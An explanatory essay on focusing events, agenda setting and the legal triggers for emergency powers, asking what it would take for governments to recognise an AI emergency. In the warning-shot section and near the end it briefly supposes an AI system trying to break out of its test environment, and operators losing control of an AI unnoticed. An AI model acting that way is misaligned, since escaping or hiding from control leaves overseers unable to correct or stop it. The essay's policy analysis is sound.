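# Focusing events and the point at which governments recognise an AI emergency

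## What is a focusing event, and how does it differ from an emergency?

A focusing event is a sudden, uncommon and harmful event that draws attention to a problem and that the public and policy makers learn of at about the same time. Political scientists use the idea to explain why governments abruptly take up problems they have neglected for years. An emergency, in the legal sense, is a status that an official or a legislature gives to a situation and that brings special powers. An earthquake can be a focusing event, but it is a legal emergency only if the government declares one.

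An emergency power is legal authority, available once a stated condition holds, to act faster or with fewer checks than ordinary law allows. According to Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in the *Introduction* to their book on states of emergency, nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions, and at least 137 countries declared an emergency between 1985 and 2019. But even the best-drafted provision is of no use until someone in office accepts that the emergency exists. People have long asked how much officials must see and understand before they accept that a flood or epidemic is an emergency. The same question now arises for AI systems, whose failures can be hard to observe from outside.

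### Kingdon's idea and Birkland's narrower one

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people working on health and transport policy. He wanted to know how issues get onto the government's agenda, meaning the problems that officials are paying attention to. Statistics such as a rising crime rate can put an issue there, but Kingdon thought they often aren't enough without a focusing event, which could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policy maker's personal experience. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine.

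Thomas Birkland, who did much to make the idea testable, thinks this list is too broad. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he points out that only the crisis or disaster happens at a definable time and place. Advocates make and spread symbols constantly, and an official's personal experience explains why that official cares about an issue but isn't an event that anyone else can date. He also excludes events that one side can plan for its own advantage, such as a protest rally.

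*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) had already used a narrower definition with five conditions. The event must be sudden, so that people discover the problem all at once. It must be relatively uncommon, because Birkland suspects that events may stop focusing attention if they become frequent. It must do harm or suggest that greater harm could follow, so an accident that could have hurt people but didn't can qualify. The harm must fall on a definable place or a group with a shared interest, so a plane crash qualifies but scattered road deaths do not, even though flying is statistically safer than driving. Finally, the public and policy makers must learn of the event at virtually the same time, which leaves officials little chance to manage the news.

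An event can meet all of these conditions without anyone knowing why it happened. Birkland once assumed that a large event would make its causes clear as well as draw attention to the problem. By 2019 he had dropped this assumption, writing that he had conflated greater attention with less ambiguity. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, journalists and members of Congress variously blamed easy access to guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and underfunded school programmes, and nothing about the shooting itself showed which explanation was right.

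Birkland calls an event that meets the conditions a *potential* focusing event, for two reasons. First, as Alexandrova (2015) observes in *Upsetting the agenda*, calling something a focusing event already means that it attracted attention, so a researcher studying which events attract attention needs a definition that does not assume the answer. Second, nobody can tell on the day of an event how much attention it will hold. Birkland looks for effects over the following two years.

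The European Council, the body of EU heads of government that Alexandrova studies, shows why the caution is needed. It issued a declaration on the Iranian earthquake of June 1990 but did not discuss the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, which killed over 200,000 people. Its next meeting after the Haitian earthquake dealt only with the Greek debt crisis. However, the EU's foreign ministers held an extraordinary meeting on Haiti, so whether that earthquake was "focusing" depends partly on whose agenda one looks at.

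### An earthquake, an oil spill and a slow leak

The table applies the definition to cases. The leak is a hypothetical example in which solvent seeps from a buried tank towards a town's wells over several years.

| Condition | Earthquake | Large tanker spill | Slow chemical leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | No |
| Uncommon | Yes, in any one place | Yes | Unclear, since many leaks may go unnoticed |
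| Harmful, or suggesting greater harm | Yes | Yes | Yes, once somebody measures it |
| Concentrated in a place or group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public and officials learn together | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Whether a large earthquake is rare depends on who is observing it. Alexandrova counts an average of 16 earthquakes a year above magnitude 7 worldwide in 2000–2012, or about one every three weeks. An earthquake of that size is a rare catastrophe for a city but close to routine for a body that monitors the whole world.

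The standard example among oil spills is the *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989, when a tanker struck a reef in Alaska. It meets every condition for a focusing event, but Birkland thinks its influence owed a good deal to circumstances. Broadcasters could show the rest of the country oiled animals and a spoiled wilderness in real time, which would have been harder twenty years earlier. He also argues that the same spill in an already industrial area would have looked like one more insult to the environment.

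The leak is not sudden, and in most versions of the story it also fails the test of simultaneity, because the tank's owner or a regulator sees the readings before the town does. In Kingdon's scheme it is an indicator, a number that gets worse. It may eventually hurt more people than the spill, but the definition sorts events by how people find out about them, not by severity. A gradual harm can still produce an event with a date when somebody publishes a finding about it. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a catalogue by the research group AI Impacts, includes the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985. Scientists had predicted the depletion, and measurements at one Antarctic site had already shown falling ozone, but governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after the discovery.

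Pandemics only partly fit the definition of a focusing event. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) applied Birkland's criteria to COVID-19 and found it rare and plainly harmful, but neither sudden nor confined to one area. People also learned of it at different times. Chinese health officials reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, the *New York Times* first covered it on 6 January, and widespread American coverage began only in February and March. Yet COVID-19 received far more attention in Congress and the *Times* than SARS, Ebola or the earlier influenza scares had. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that indicators and events lie on a continuum, and that cases which accumulate within weeks can draw attention much as a disaster does. Other scholars use the term more loosely. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a recent article, calls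 the pandemic a prime example of a focusing event.

Two more terms belong to the leak's end of that continuum. A creeping crisis is a threat that builds over time and gets uneven attention but no full response. The smaller events that foreshadow it, such as a few dead fish in the stream below the tank, are called precursor events.

### Attention, new law and emergency action

A disaster can put an issue on the agenda, lead a legislature to change the law, or prompt a government to use an emergency power. These outcomes need not occur together, though accounts of disasters often conflate them. School shootings in the United States repeatedly reach the agenda but seldom lead to policy change, as DeLeo and colleagues note. The *Exxon Valdez* spill drew attention and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, ending what the publisher's summary of Birkland's *After Disaster* calls a fourteen-year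 logjam in Congress. In 2020 the Indian government imposed a national lockdown by executive decree, without declaring a state of emergency or involving parliament at any point.

Officials can start preparing for an emergency before the public is paying attention. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention activated its incident management structure for the new coronavirus on 7 January 2020, weeks before most Americans were reading about the virus. This was an internal step that used no special legal powers.

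Research on focusing events mostly measures the agenda and the law. DeLeo and colleagues tracked the agenda by counting stories in the *Times* and entries in the *Congressional Record*, which records what members say on the floor. They tracked policy change by listing the eleven COVID-19 laws that Congress passed between March and August 2020. Neither count covers the use of emergency powers, so it is not safe to infer from this research when governments will use them. A new law needs a majority and usually a long public argument, whereas a handful of people may be able to use an emergency power within a day, on information that the public does not have. Public attention might therefore matter less to them, or it might matter more because they want cover for a drastic step.

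A separate, younger line of research studies emergency declarations directly. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018) described *Why do governments call a state of emergency?* as the first systematic study of what leads to them. In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2020) found across 79 countries that more terrorist incidents make a declaration more likely. They also found that declarations are less likely in election years, and suppose that this is because governments expect them to be unpopular.

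The pandemic gave the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt a much larger sample, since 99 governments had declared an emergency by 10 May 2020. In *This time is different?* (2021), they found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when their constitutions would give them more additional power for doing so. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but in their own estimates the number of recorded infections also made a declaration significantly more likely. Their models include no measure of press or legislative attention, so they do not test the link between a focusing event and a declaration.

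This work also suggests that a declaration is not proof that a government has sincerely recognised a danger. When a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic shortly after Rafael Trujillo became president in 1930, he used it as a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law. The Indian lockdown shows that a government may also act drastically on a threat without ever declaring an emergency.

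### Trigger, threshold, attribution and time

A trigger is the condition, written in law or set by practice, that must be met before officials may use an emergency power. If a constitution permits a state of emergency after a natural disaster, the disaster is the trigger. The wording of these conditions varies widely between emergency laws.

The recognition threshold is the amount of evidence that those who hold emergency powers need before they accept that an emergency exists and are willing to act on it. It is a property of people and institutions, whereas a trigger is a rule. Two mayors with the same legal trigger for closing contaminated wells can have very different thresholds. One might close them after a single bad sample, while the other waits for a third laboratory to confirm the result. Thresholds are hard to measure. Italy declared its COVID-19 emergency on 31 January 2020 and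 many other governments followed only in March, but part of that gap may reflect how far the virus had spread in each country rather than different thresholds.

Attribution is a judgement about who or what caused a harm, and those who must act have to accept it. When TWA flight 800 crashed in 1996, the disaster looked like the earlier bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie. Investigators eventually concluded that fuel vapour had exploded in a nearly empty tank. Police and intelligence services would have dealt with a bomb, but a faulty tank is a problem for aircraft engineers, so a wrong attribution can give the problem to the wrong people.

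The decisive period is the time when intervention can still prevent most of the harm. For the leaking tank, it ends around when the solvent reaches the wells. If the cautious mayor's third result arrives a week later, the threshold was too high for this leak, even if it would have been sensible for a slower one.

### Warning shots and fire alarms

People who work on the risks of advanced AI have their own words for events that change minds, and AI Impacts notes that they use them inconsistently. One definition it reproduces reserves "warning shot" for a global catastrophe that makes people more concerned about later and worse ones. The broader sense is more useful for the incidents that have actually occurred: a warning shot is an AI incident, short of irreversible catastrophe, that makes people with power take the larger risk seriously. The larger risk is often loss of control, a situation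 in which an AI system acts outside its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. (The "trigger event" of protest theory, a shocking incident that brings a social problem vividly to public notice, has nothing to do with a legal trigger.)

A focusing event can concern any problem, but the public has to hear of it. Whether an event is a warning shot depends on what powerful people come to believe. If a laboratory privately told three ministers that one of its systems had tried to break out of its test environment, and the ministers changed their view of the danger, that would be a warning shot but not a focusing event. An AI scandal that filled the news for a month without changing any minister's view of the larger risk could be a focusing event without being a warning shot.

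A warning shot can be a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. However, people can interpret a near miss in opposite ways. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no visible damage and by all accounts killed nobody. Birkland recounts that supporters of nuclear power presented it to Congress as a success because the plant's layers of backup systems had worked.

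A fire alarm differs from both a focusing event and an emergency. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the phrase in a 2017 essay for something that makes it common knowledge that action is acceptable, meaning that each person knows it and knows that the others know it too. In a passage that Isegoria's *What’s a fire alarm for?* reproduces, he says that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door. People leave the building anyway, because nobody will think them foolish for leaving once the alarm rings.

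Yudkowsky claimed that no such signal exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities. The explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* uses the example of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The medal would have been a fire alarm only if there had been wide agreement that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. People had also proposed chess, Go and the Turing test as signs, but machines passed them without creating wide agreement that AGI was imminent. The same difficulty can delay an emergency declaration. A minister may be privately convinced by a warning shot but still wait, because nothing has yet happened that would make a declaration look reasonable to colleagues who have not seen the same evidence.

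## Which disasters seize political attention, and which do not?

Most disasters never reach the top of a government's agenda. Those that do have usually caused visible harm, often in a place the government cares about. The number of deaths matters less than one might expect. A disaster is also more likely to get attention if experts or campaigners already know what they want done.

### Earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents

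Birkland compared these four hazards in *After Disaster* to find out why some disasters draw more attention than others. His lecture *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards* (2005) summarises his model, in which attention depends on media coverage, the deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many people and groups speak up about the issue, and the tone in which they discuss existing policy. He judged what Congress was concerned with by what witnesses talked about at its hearings.

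Congressional witnesses who referred to a particular earthquake or hurricane mostly discussed disaster relief. When witnesses discussed earthquakes in general, they talked mainly about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal programme for limiting damage from future earthquakes. Those who discussed hurricanes in general still talked mostly about relief. Congress therefore heard about earthquake safety even between disasters, while discussion of hurricanes was mainly about paying for the damage.

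Birkland thinks that whether a disaster seizes political attention depends on who is ready to make use of it. He calls natural disaster policy a "policy without publics", in which technical experts have to supply the pressure that voters do not. Earthquakes had such experts, who founded the Seismological Society of America in 1906, the year of the San Francisco earthquake, while local boosters were denying the danger. California passed the Field Act, which required better school buildings, after the Long Beach earthquake of 1933, and laws on hospitals and fault zones after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971. Even an earthquake in Mexico City in 1985 prompted two Californian laws. At the federal level, scientists and sympathetic politicians, among them President Carter's science adviser Frank Press, secured the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Act in 1977. The equivalent programme for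 wind dates only from 2004.

Birkland could find no other hurricane that influenced state policy as much as Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. The storm exposed shoddy construction and poor enforcement of the building code. Florida then tightened the code and set up a fund for catastrophic losses.

The two hazards differ in more than their organised experts. An earthquake comes without warning, which Birkland thinks creates more dread, while forecasts let people prepare for hurricanes and get used to them. Engineers can strengthen a building against earthquakes, but protection against hurricanes depends on limits to land use, which are generally unpopular. Comparing only two hazards cannot separate the effects of these differences. Birkland also had to use judgement in pairing laws with earthquakes. For example, he lists the Alaskan earthquake of 1964 among the causes of an act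 that Congress passed thirteen years later.

For oil spills and nuclear accidents, Birkland puts more weight on how visible the damage was. The *Exxon Valdez* spill did highly visible damage, while the effects of Three Mile Island were intangible and had less concrete political results. But nuclear power also had organised defenders. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after a disaster. Birkland estimates that there was a lot of this activity after the *Exxon Valdez* spill but not much after a ValuJet airliner crashed in 1996, because the airline had few allies.

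Organisation can therefore increase or reduce a disaster's political effect. Signé (2026) reviews this research in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* and concludes that the same event could have quite different effects, depending on whether the public already cares about the issue, whether groups are ready to mobilise, and how clear the event's causes and harms are.

### What European leaders chose to discuss

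Studying only famous disasters reveals little about those that politicians ignored. Alexandrova tried to include both by combining three international databases into a list of 4,725 potential focusing events outside the European Union between 1975 and 2012. The list comprised 3,615 disasters that had killed at least 1,000 people or affected at least 10,000; 184 terrorist attacks with at least 100 dead or injured; and 926 entries for armed conflicts, one for each conflict in each year. She then checked which events appeared in the European Council's Conclusions, the official text it issues after a meeting.

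The leaders took up 97 of the events, or about 2 per cent. They discussed roughly 7 per cent of the conflicts and terrorist attacks but only 0.5 per cent of the disasters. Alexandrova also ran a regression for 1988–2012 that allowed for deaths, location, trade and several other factors. Its coefficient implies that the odds of discussion were almost ten times as high for man-made events as for natural ones. (The article's text gives the difference as 0.10 per cent, apparently because it presents an odds ratio of 0.10 as a percentage.)

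"Man-made" here means violent. Alexandrova counted industrial accidents with natural disasters, so her result does not show that leaders care more about a chemical explosion than a flood. She suggests that they prefer to discuss violence because they can hope to prevent more of it and can blame somebody. The European Council's job may also be part of the explanation. Heads of government need to agree on a common position when there is a war near the border, while a distant flood mostly requires aid, which other bodies can arrange.

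The effect also may not be general. When Alexandrova let the effect of the death toll differ between the two types, the gap between them was statistically significant only for events that killed between about 150,000 and 510,000 people, and few events are that deadly.

Each additional 1,000 deaths raised the odds of discussion by only about 0.85 per cent for disasters and 4 per cent for violent events. An earthquake that killed 20,000 people would have odds only about 17 per cent better than one that killed 1,000, and the odds for both would be tiny. Location mattered far more for violent events, whose odds were about seven times as high if they happened in a neighbouring country. Among disasters in the neighbourhood, only the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 got any attention, and Alexandrova left it out of the regression because she lacked trade data.

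An event was also less likely to reach the agenda if it happened in a year with many other events, or in a country where such events were common. Alexandrova describes the second pattern as a kind of disaster fatigue. This supports Birkland's suspicion that frequent events stop focusing attention, but it is harder to reconcile with his account of California, where repeated earthquakes led to more and more laws. This may be because Californians were learning from their own earthquakes, whereas European leaders were considering events elsewhere.

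### COVID-19 and other long crises

COVID-19 dominated politics even though DeLeo and colleagues found that it was not sudden, local or discovered by everyone at once. About eight weeks passed between China's report of the first cluster and the first known community spread in the United States, whereas officials have only a few days of warning before a hurricane.

DeLeo and colleagues compared COVID-19 with SARS, Ebola, bird flu and swine flu by estimating how their counts of *New York Times* stories and *Congressional Record* entries rose with the number of human cases worldwide, over 103 quarters from 1995 to 2020. A one-standard-deviation increase in COVID-19 cases, about 1.7 million, went with almost 70 per cent more entries in the *Record* and over 300 per cent more stories in the *Times*. They read these percentages directly from their coefficients, and in the usual form of this model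 the larger ones would be higher. The percentages also rest on only nine months of the pandemic.

In the older outbreaks in the same data, attention only loosely followed the number of people who fell ill. A standard deviation was about 685 cases for SARS and only about eight for bird flu, yet those eight cases were associated with 32 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*. Bird flu had no statistically significant effect on coverage in the *Times*, while the 2014 Ebola epidemic had a clear effect on the newspaper and none on Congress.

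Officials can take a threat seriously without a great public shock. Bird flu never became a pandemic, but the possibility led American policy makers to revisit vaccine liability laws and their arrangements for health emergencies. They had time to do this because cases accumulated slowly over several years.

DeLeo and colleagues place indicators and events on a continuum, and they build on this idea to classify crises by how fast signs of trouble accumulate and how long the effects last.

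| | Effects last weeks or a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
|---|---|---|
| **Signs accumulate gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s | Bird flu |
| **Signs accumulate rapidly** | SARS in 2003, most natural disasters | COVID-19 |

Outbreaks such as the early Ebola ones rarely get enough attention in Washington to change policy. Most disasters studied in earlier research were rapid and brief, and they faded from the agenda almost as quickly as they reached it. COVID-19 was also rapid, but it persisted. People stopped following individual cases and came to see the pandemic as a single event, and attention rose again at milestones such as 100,000 deaths. A crisis like this can give advocates several chances to change policy rather than one. However, the laws Congress passed in the first months mostly paid for relief, testing and treatment, and did little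 to prevent another pandemic.

The boundaries between the categories are loose, as the authors acknowledge, and a crisis can move from one to another. Nobody knows at the start how long an outbreak will last. The scheme is therefore more useful for sorting past crises than for helping an official identify what kind of crisis has just begun.

### Ignoring signals and then overreacting

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offer a more general explanation, called punctuated equilibrium, of why governments neglect a problem for years and then do a great deal at once. As Cairney (2011) explains in *Understanding Public Policy*, senior politicians can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small groups of officials and interest groups who agree on what the problem is. These insiders often keep others out by presenting the issue as solved, dull or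 too technical.

Insiders can control a policy area for decades. They lose control when excluded groups persuade a new audience, such as a court or another congressional committee, to see the issue differently. More people then get involved and propose other solutions, and policy may change quickly. This happened to the insiders who ran American nuclear power policy. A disaster can start the process, but Baumgartner and Jones do not equate a large policy change with a single event, because the upheaval may go on for years.

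In later work Jones and Baumgartner concentrated on how people and organisations handle information. Changing course takes time and money, so officials react as little as possible to each new signal, and the problem gets worse. When something striking finally gets their attention, they overreact to make up for the signals they missed. Suppose a town's flood defences need 2 per cent more money every year. A council that behaves as Jones and Baumgartner describe might add nothing for nine years and then, after a flood in the tenth, add 40 per cent, although about 22 per cent would have been enough to catch up.

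If many governments behave like the second council, the yearly percentage changes in their spending programmes should follow a recognisable statistical pattern. A government that adjusted each programme to many small, independent pressures would produce something close to a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner found that changes in US federal spending instead form a curve with a tall, narrow peak, because most programmes barely change, and long tails, because a few change enormously. Medium-sized changes are rarer than in a bell curve.

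Statisticians measure this shape by kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 98 programmes out of 100 stay the same, one grows by half and one shrinks by half, the kurtosis is 50.

Neglect followed by overreaction would tend to produce a high kurtosis, but a high kurtosis does not prove that this happened. Wars and recessions come in bursts, so even a government that responded promptly and in proportion would sometimes make very large changes. Calling a change an overreaction also requires knowing what size would have been right.

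Not all sudden shifts in political attention follow disasters. Alexandrova cites a 2012 study by van Assche of the Belgian government's agenda, which found that about 40 per cent of the large jumps in attention were related to focusing events. That is a substantial share, especially since elections and changes of leader seemed to have no effect, but more than half of the jumps need another explanation.

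### Narrative numbing

Dramatic events may also attract less attention than they once did. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in 2026, tracks a year of Google searches for each of 18 hurricanes, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six from during it and six from after. Public interest was significantly lower during the pandemic than before it, and remained lower afterwards.

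The article attributes this to the flood of information, misinformation and disinformation that the pandemic brought in a polarised political climate. After a disaster, advocates normally try to tell a story about what it means and how to prevent another one. Such a story has less effect on people who have already heard too many conflicting ones.

Numbing is an interpretation of the measured fall in searches. With only six hurricanes per period, one exceptional storm could change a group's average. COVID-19 may also have left people with less attention for other news during the pandemic, much as European leaders had less attention for each crisis in a busy year. This explains the low interest afterwards less easily, but by then some people may have been following storms on social media instead of searching for them.

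It is also unclear how much officials respond when the public loses interest. Signé describes a study by Schiff (2024) of attention to AI on social media and in Congress, which found that public attention to AI in general led attention among policy makers. When Schiff separated the topics, this held only for the economic side of AI. Public discussion of AI's ethical implications had no such influence, even though policy makers were paying more attention to ethics. If the same is true of AI accidents, an incident that people discuss as a threat to jobs or markets might reach Congress more easily than one they discuss as a moral problem.

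### The disasters missing from the samples

These studies suggest that attention depends more on whether people can see a harm than on how large it is. Oil on a beach drew more attention than an invisible release of radiation, and a few cases of bird flu concerned Congress more than thousands of cases of Ebola. But a harm can be visible without a catastrophe. Seismologists kept Congress aware of earthquakes between disasters, and health officials could point to bird flu as a warning of something worse.

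None of the studies measures visibility directly, and all begin with events that somebody noticed. DeLeo and colleagues chose six of the largest and most significant outbreaks of new diseases since 1995. The article on narrative numbing uses hurricanes that were already a matter of public concern. Alexandrova's sample is much better in this respect, because it contains thousands of events that European leaders ignored. Even so, it includes only disasters for which a database recorded enough people as dead or affected.

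Alexandrova's study excluded the wrecks of the tankers *Amoco Cadiz* in 1978 and *Prestige* in 2002, although both caused large oil spills and the European Council discussed both. She argues that such omissions were systematic and should not have affected her results, but systematic omissions are the most likely to distort a result. Excluding events that harm the environment rather than people removed some of the cases that could show whether leaders respond to damage that kills no one.

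Undetected harms are a larger gap, since no database can list them. Suppose that 100 serious failures occur, people notice 40 of them, and leaders discuss 10. A researcher who knew only about the 40 would conclude that one serious failure in four reaches the agenda, when the true figure is one in ten. The researcher also couldn't find out what the other 60 had in common. Those 60 would include any case in which an operator lost control of an AI system for a week and nobody, including the operator, noticed.

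## What must be shown before emergency powers can be used?

Emergency laws usually require little evidence. Most let officials act on a threat before it has hurt anyone, and few require them to know its cause. A president, a governor or a few ministers normally make the decision, and they often want more evidence than the law requires.

### Federal law in the United States

The *National Emergencies Act* (1976) lets the President declare a national emergency to unlock special powers in other statutes, but it does not define "emergency". The Act does not require him to show that any harm has happened or is about to happen, and it sets no standard of proof. He must publish the proclamation, send it to Congress and name the provisions he means to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner, but only by enacting a joint resolution, which the President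 can veto.

The Congressional Research Service, in *National Emergency Powers*, calls these requirements "procedural formalities". It adds that courts can review whether a use of emergency power is legal, but the Act gives judges almost no standard for assessing a declaration. The statute that supplies the power may set more specific criteria. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which Presidents use for most economic sanctions, applies only to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. To use those powers, a President therefore has to say roughly where the threat comes from.

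The Stafford Act governs federal help after disasters and allows two kinds of declaration, defined in *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the US Code. An "emergency" is any occasion when the President determines that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property or public health, or to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". The President can declare one while a hurricane is still at sea. A "major disaster" releases much more aid but has a stricter definition. Damage must already have occurred, and it must come from a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause", from a fire, flood or explosion.

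The President can declare a major disaster after a building explodes, even if nobody knows why it exploded. For other kinds of harm, such as poisoned water, it matters a great deal whether the cause was natural. Congress introduced this difference in 1988. Until then, the definitions of an emergency and a major disaster had both ended with a catch-all for any "other catastrophe". Congress removed the list of causes from the definition of an emergency, but only the catch-all from the definition of a major disaster.

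The stricter definition has kept aid from people who were being harmed. When lead contaminated the drinking water of Flint, Michigan, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) refused a major disaster declaration. *Stafford Act Assistance and Acts of Terrorism* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) cites Flint as a case that did not meet the definition. President Obama declared an emergency instead, which provided less aid.

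FEMA also looks for evidence that the definition does not mention. It generally recommends a major disaster declaration if damage to public infrastructure exceeds a threshold per resident, which the Congressional Research Service gives as $1.42. In a state of 20 million people, the threshold is about $28 million, so a shooting that killed dozens of people could fall far below it. The President can ignore the recommendation, and the Stafford Act forbids him to deny aid solely because of such a formula. These rules mostly determine who pays for a recovery, which may be why FEMA measures damage to roads and buildings so carefully.

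### Texas and the United Kingdom

Many American states have laws that expressly cover man-made disasters. The Texas Disaster Act of 1975, which is fairly typical, defines a disaster as the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe damage, injury or loss from "any natural or man-made cause". Its examples include floods, epidemics, oil spills and cybersecurity events. The governor can declare a disaster on finding that one has occurred or is imminent.

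*Emergency powers*, Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, sets more careful tests. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare includes death, illness, and disruption to transport, health services, communications, or supplies of money, food or energy.

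Ministers may make emergency regulations if three conditions hold:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. New rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it.
3. The need for those rules is urgent.

The solvent seeping from a buried tank towards a town's wells shows how the conditions work. The first is easy to meet, because the leak threatens to contaminate the town's water and so counts as an emergency under the definition even if nobody has drunk any solvent. The second might not be met, because a regulator may be able to close the wells under ordinary law. Ordinary powers do not rule out emergency ones, however, if relying on them would risk serious delay or if they might not be effective enough. The third depends on how soon the solvent will reach the wells. If it will take four years, Parliament has time to pass a normal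 law.

A slow threat is therefore more likely to fail the urgency requirement than to fall outside the definition of an emergency. This is a problem if the last chance to prevent the harm comes years before the harm itself. The wording doesn't prevent ministers from arguing that the need is urgent because that chance is about to pass, but they would have to persuade people who could see that the water was still clean.

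Ministers do not generally have to identify the cause of an emergency, and the new rules may deal with one of its effects rather than its source. If telephone networks failed across the country, ministers could act on the disruption to communications before anyone knew whether a software fault or an attack had caused it. But they could not treat the failure as a threat to national security without attributing it to war or terrorism.

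The table compares the five triggers.

| Trigger | Must harm have happened? | Must officials name a cause? | Who decides? | What proof is required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act | No | No, but the statute that supplies the power may require it | The President | None stated |
| Stafford Act, emergency | No, a threat is enough | No | The President, usually at a governor's request | The President's determination that states need federal help |
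| Stafford Act, major disaster | Yes | Only if the harm is not a fire, flood or explosion | The President, at a governor's request | Damage that the President considers severe enough |
| Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | No, "about to occur" is enough | Only for threats to national security | The monarch in Council, or a senior minister if that would cause serious delay | The decision-maker must be "satisfied" that the conditions hold |
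| Texas Disaster Act | No, an imminent threat is enough | No | The governor | The governor's finding |

Four of the five allow action before any harm occurs. But Frazier (2026), in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal to invoke emergency powers before an actual emergency.

### The law or the official's judgement

The official's judgement usually limits the use of emergency powers more than the legal test does. A President can declare a national emergency without meeting any legal test of evidence, so a President who holds back does so for some other reason. The British conditions are more substantive, but they depend on the minister being "satisfied" that they are met. A court could review whether a minister had reasonable grounds for being satisfied, but could not order a reluctant minister to become satisfied.

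After a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, Florida's governor asked for an emergency declaration, but FEMA turned him down. The Congressional Research Service thinks a mass shooting would probably meet the broad definition of an emergency, but the federal government disagreed with the governor about whether Florida needed federal help to cope.

The British government did not use Part 2 for COVID-19, although the pandemic caused illness and disrupted health services on an enormous scale. BASW's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a guide from the British Association of Social Workers, notes that the government relaxed councils' duties in adult social care and suspended several legal protections for children in care without using the Act. It is hard to say whether the law ruled out using Part 2 or ministers chose not to use it. They had time to take a bill through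 Parliament, which weakened any claim that emergency regulations were necessary, but they also preferred ordinary legislation.

Over time the law has become an even looser constraint. According to *Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt 2021), about 70 per cent of countries had emergency provisions in their constitutions at the end of the Second World War, and about 90 per cent by 2000. Constitutions also list a growing number of conditions that justify declaring an emergency.

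### The WHO's two thresholds

The International Health Regulations of the World Health Organization (WHO), which bind almost every country, set separate standards of evidence for reporting a danger and for declaring an emergency. Annex 2 contains the test for reporting.

A government that learns of a possible threat first checks whether the disease is on a short list that includes smallpox and SARS. Even one case of those must go to the WHO. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, health officials answer four questions:

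1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the four questions must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making its assessment. The bar is low, since 11 of the 16 possible sets of answers require notification. Not knowing the cause can help to meet it, because the guidance in the annex treats an unknown agent as a reason to call an event unusual.

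The Wuhan pneumonia cluster shows how little evidence the test requires. By 3 January 2020 China had told the WHO of 44 patients, 11 of them severely ill, and nobody had identified the cause. The severe cases supported a yes to the first question and the unknown cause a yes to the second. Those two answers were enough for notification, so nobody had to show that the disease passed between people or would spread beyond China.

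Declaring a "public health emergency of international concern" is harder. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. The Director-General of the WHO decides after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. He also weighs the scientific evidence and the risks to health and international traffic. The declaration mainly allows him to issue temporary recommendations, which governments may ignore.

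A needless notification takes up some WHO staff time, but a needless declaration can lead other countries to close their borders to the country that reported the outbreak. If both steps required the same evidence, the WHO would either hear about outbreaks too late or declare emergencies far too often.

### What changed between 23 and 30 January 2020

The expert committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and was divided on both days, so it did not advise a declaration. Several members thought it was too early. China had by then reported 557 confirmed cases, about a quarter of them severe, and 17 deaths. The committee knew that the virus was passing between people in China, and it had an early estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. Travellers had carried the virus to several other countries, but the WHO had no evidence that anyone had caught it from another person outside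 China.

On 30 January the committee advised a declaration, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, made one the same day. China then had 7,711 confirmed cases and 170 deaths. The committee also heard of 83 cases in 18 other countries. Only seven of those patients had not travelled to China, but they included people in three countries who had caught the virus from someone else.

Tedros said that the declaration was mainly a response to events outside China, and he was particularly worried about countries with weak health systems. The handful of infections abroad therefore mattered more to him than the fourteenfold rise in Chinese cases. The infections abroad showed that the virus could spread in places that had seen only a few travellers, which the committee could previously only infer.

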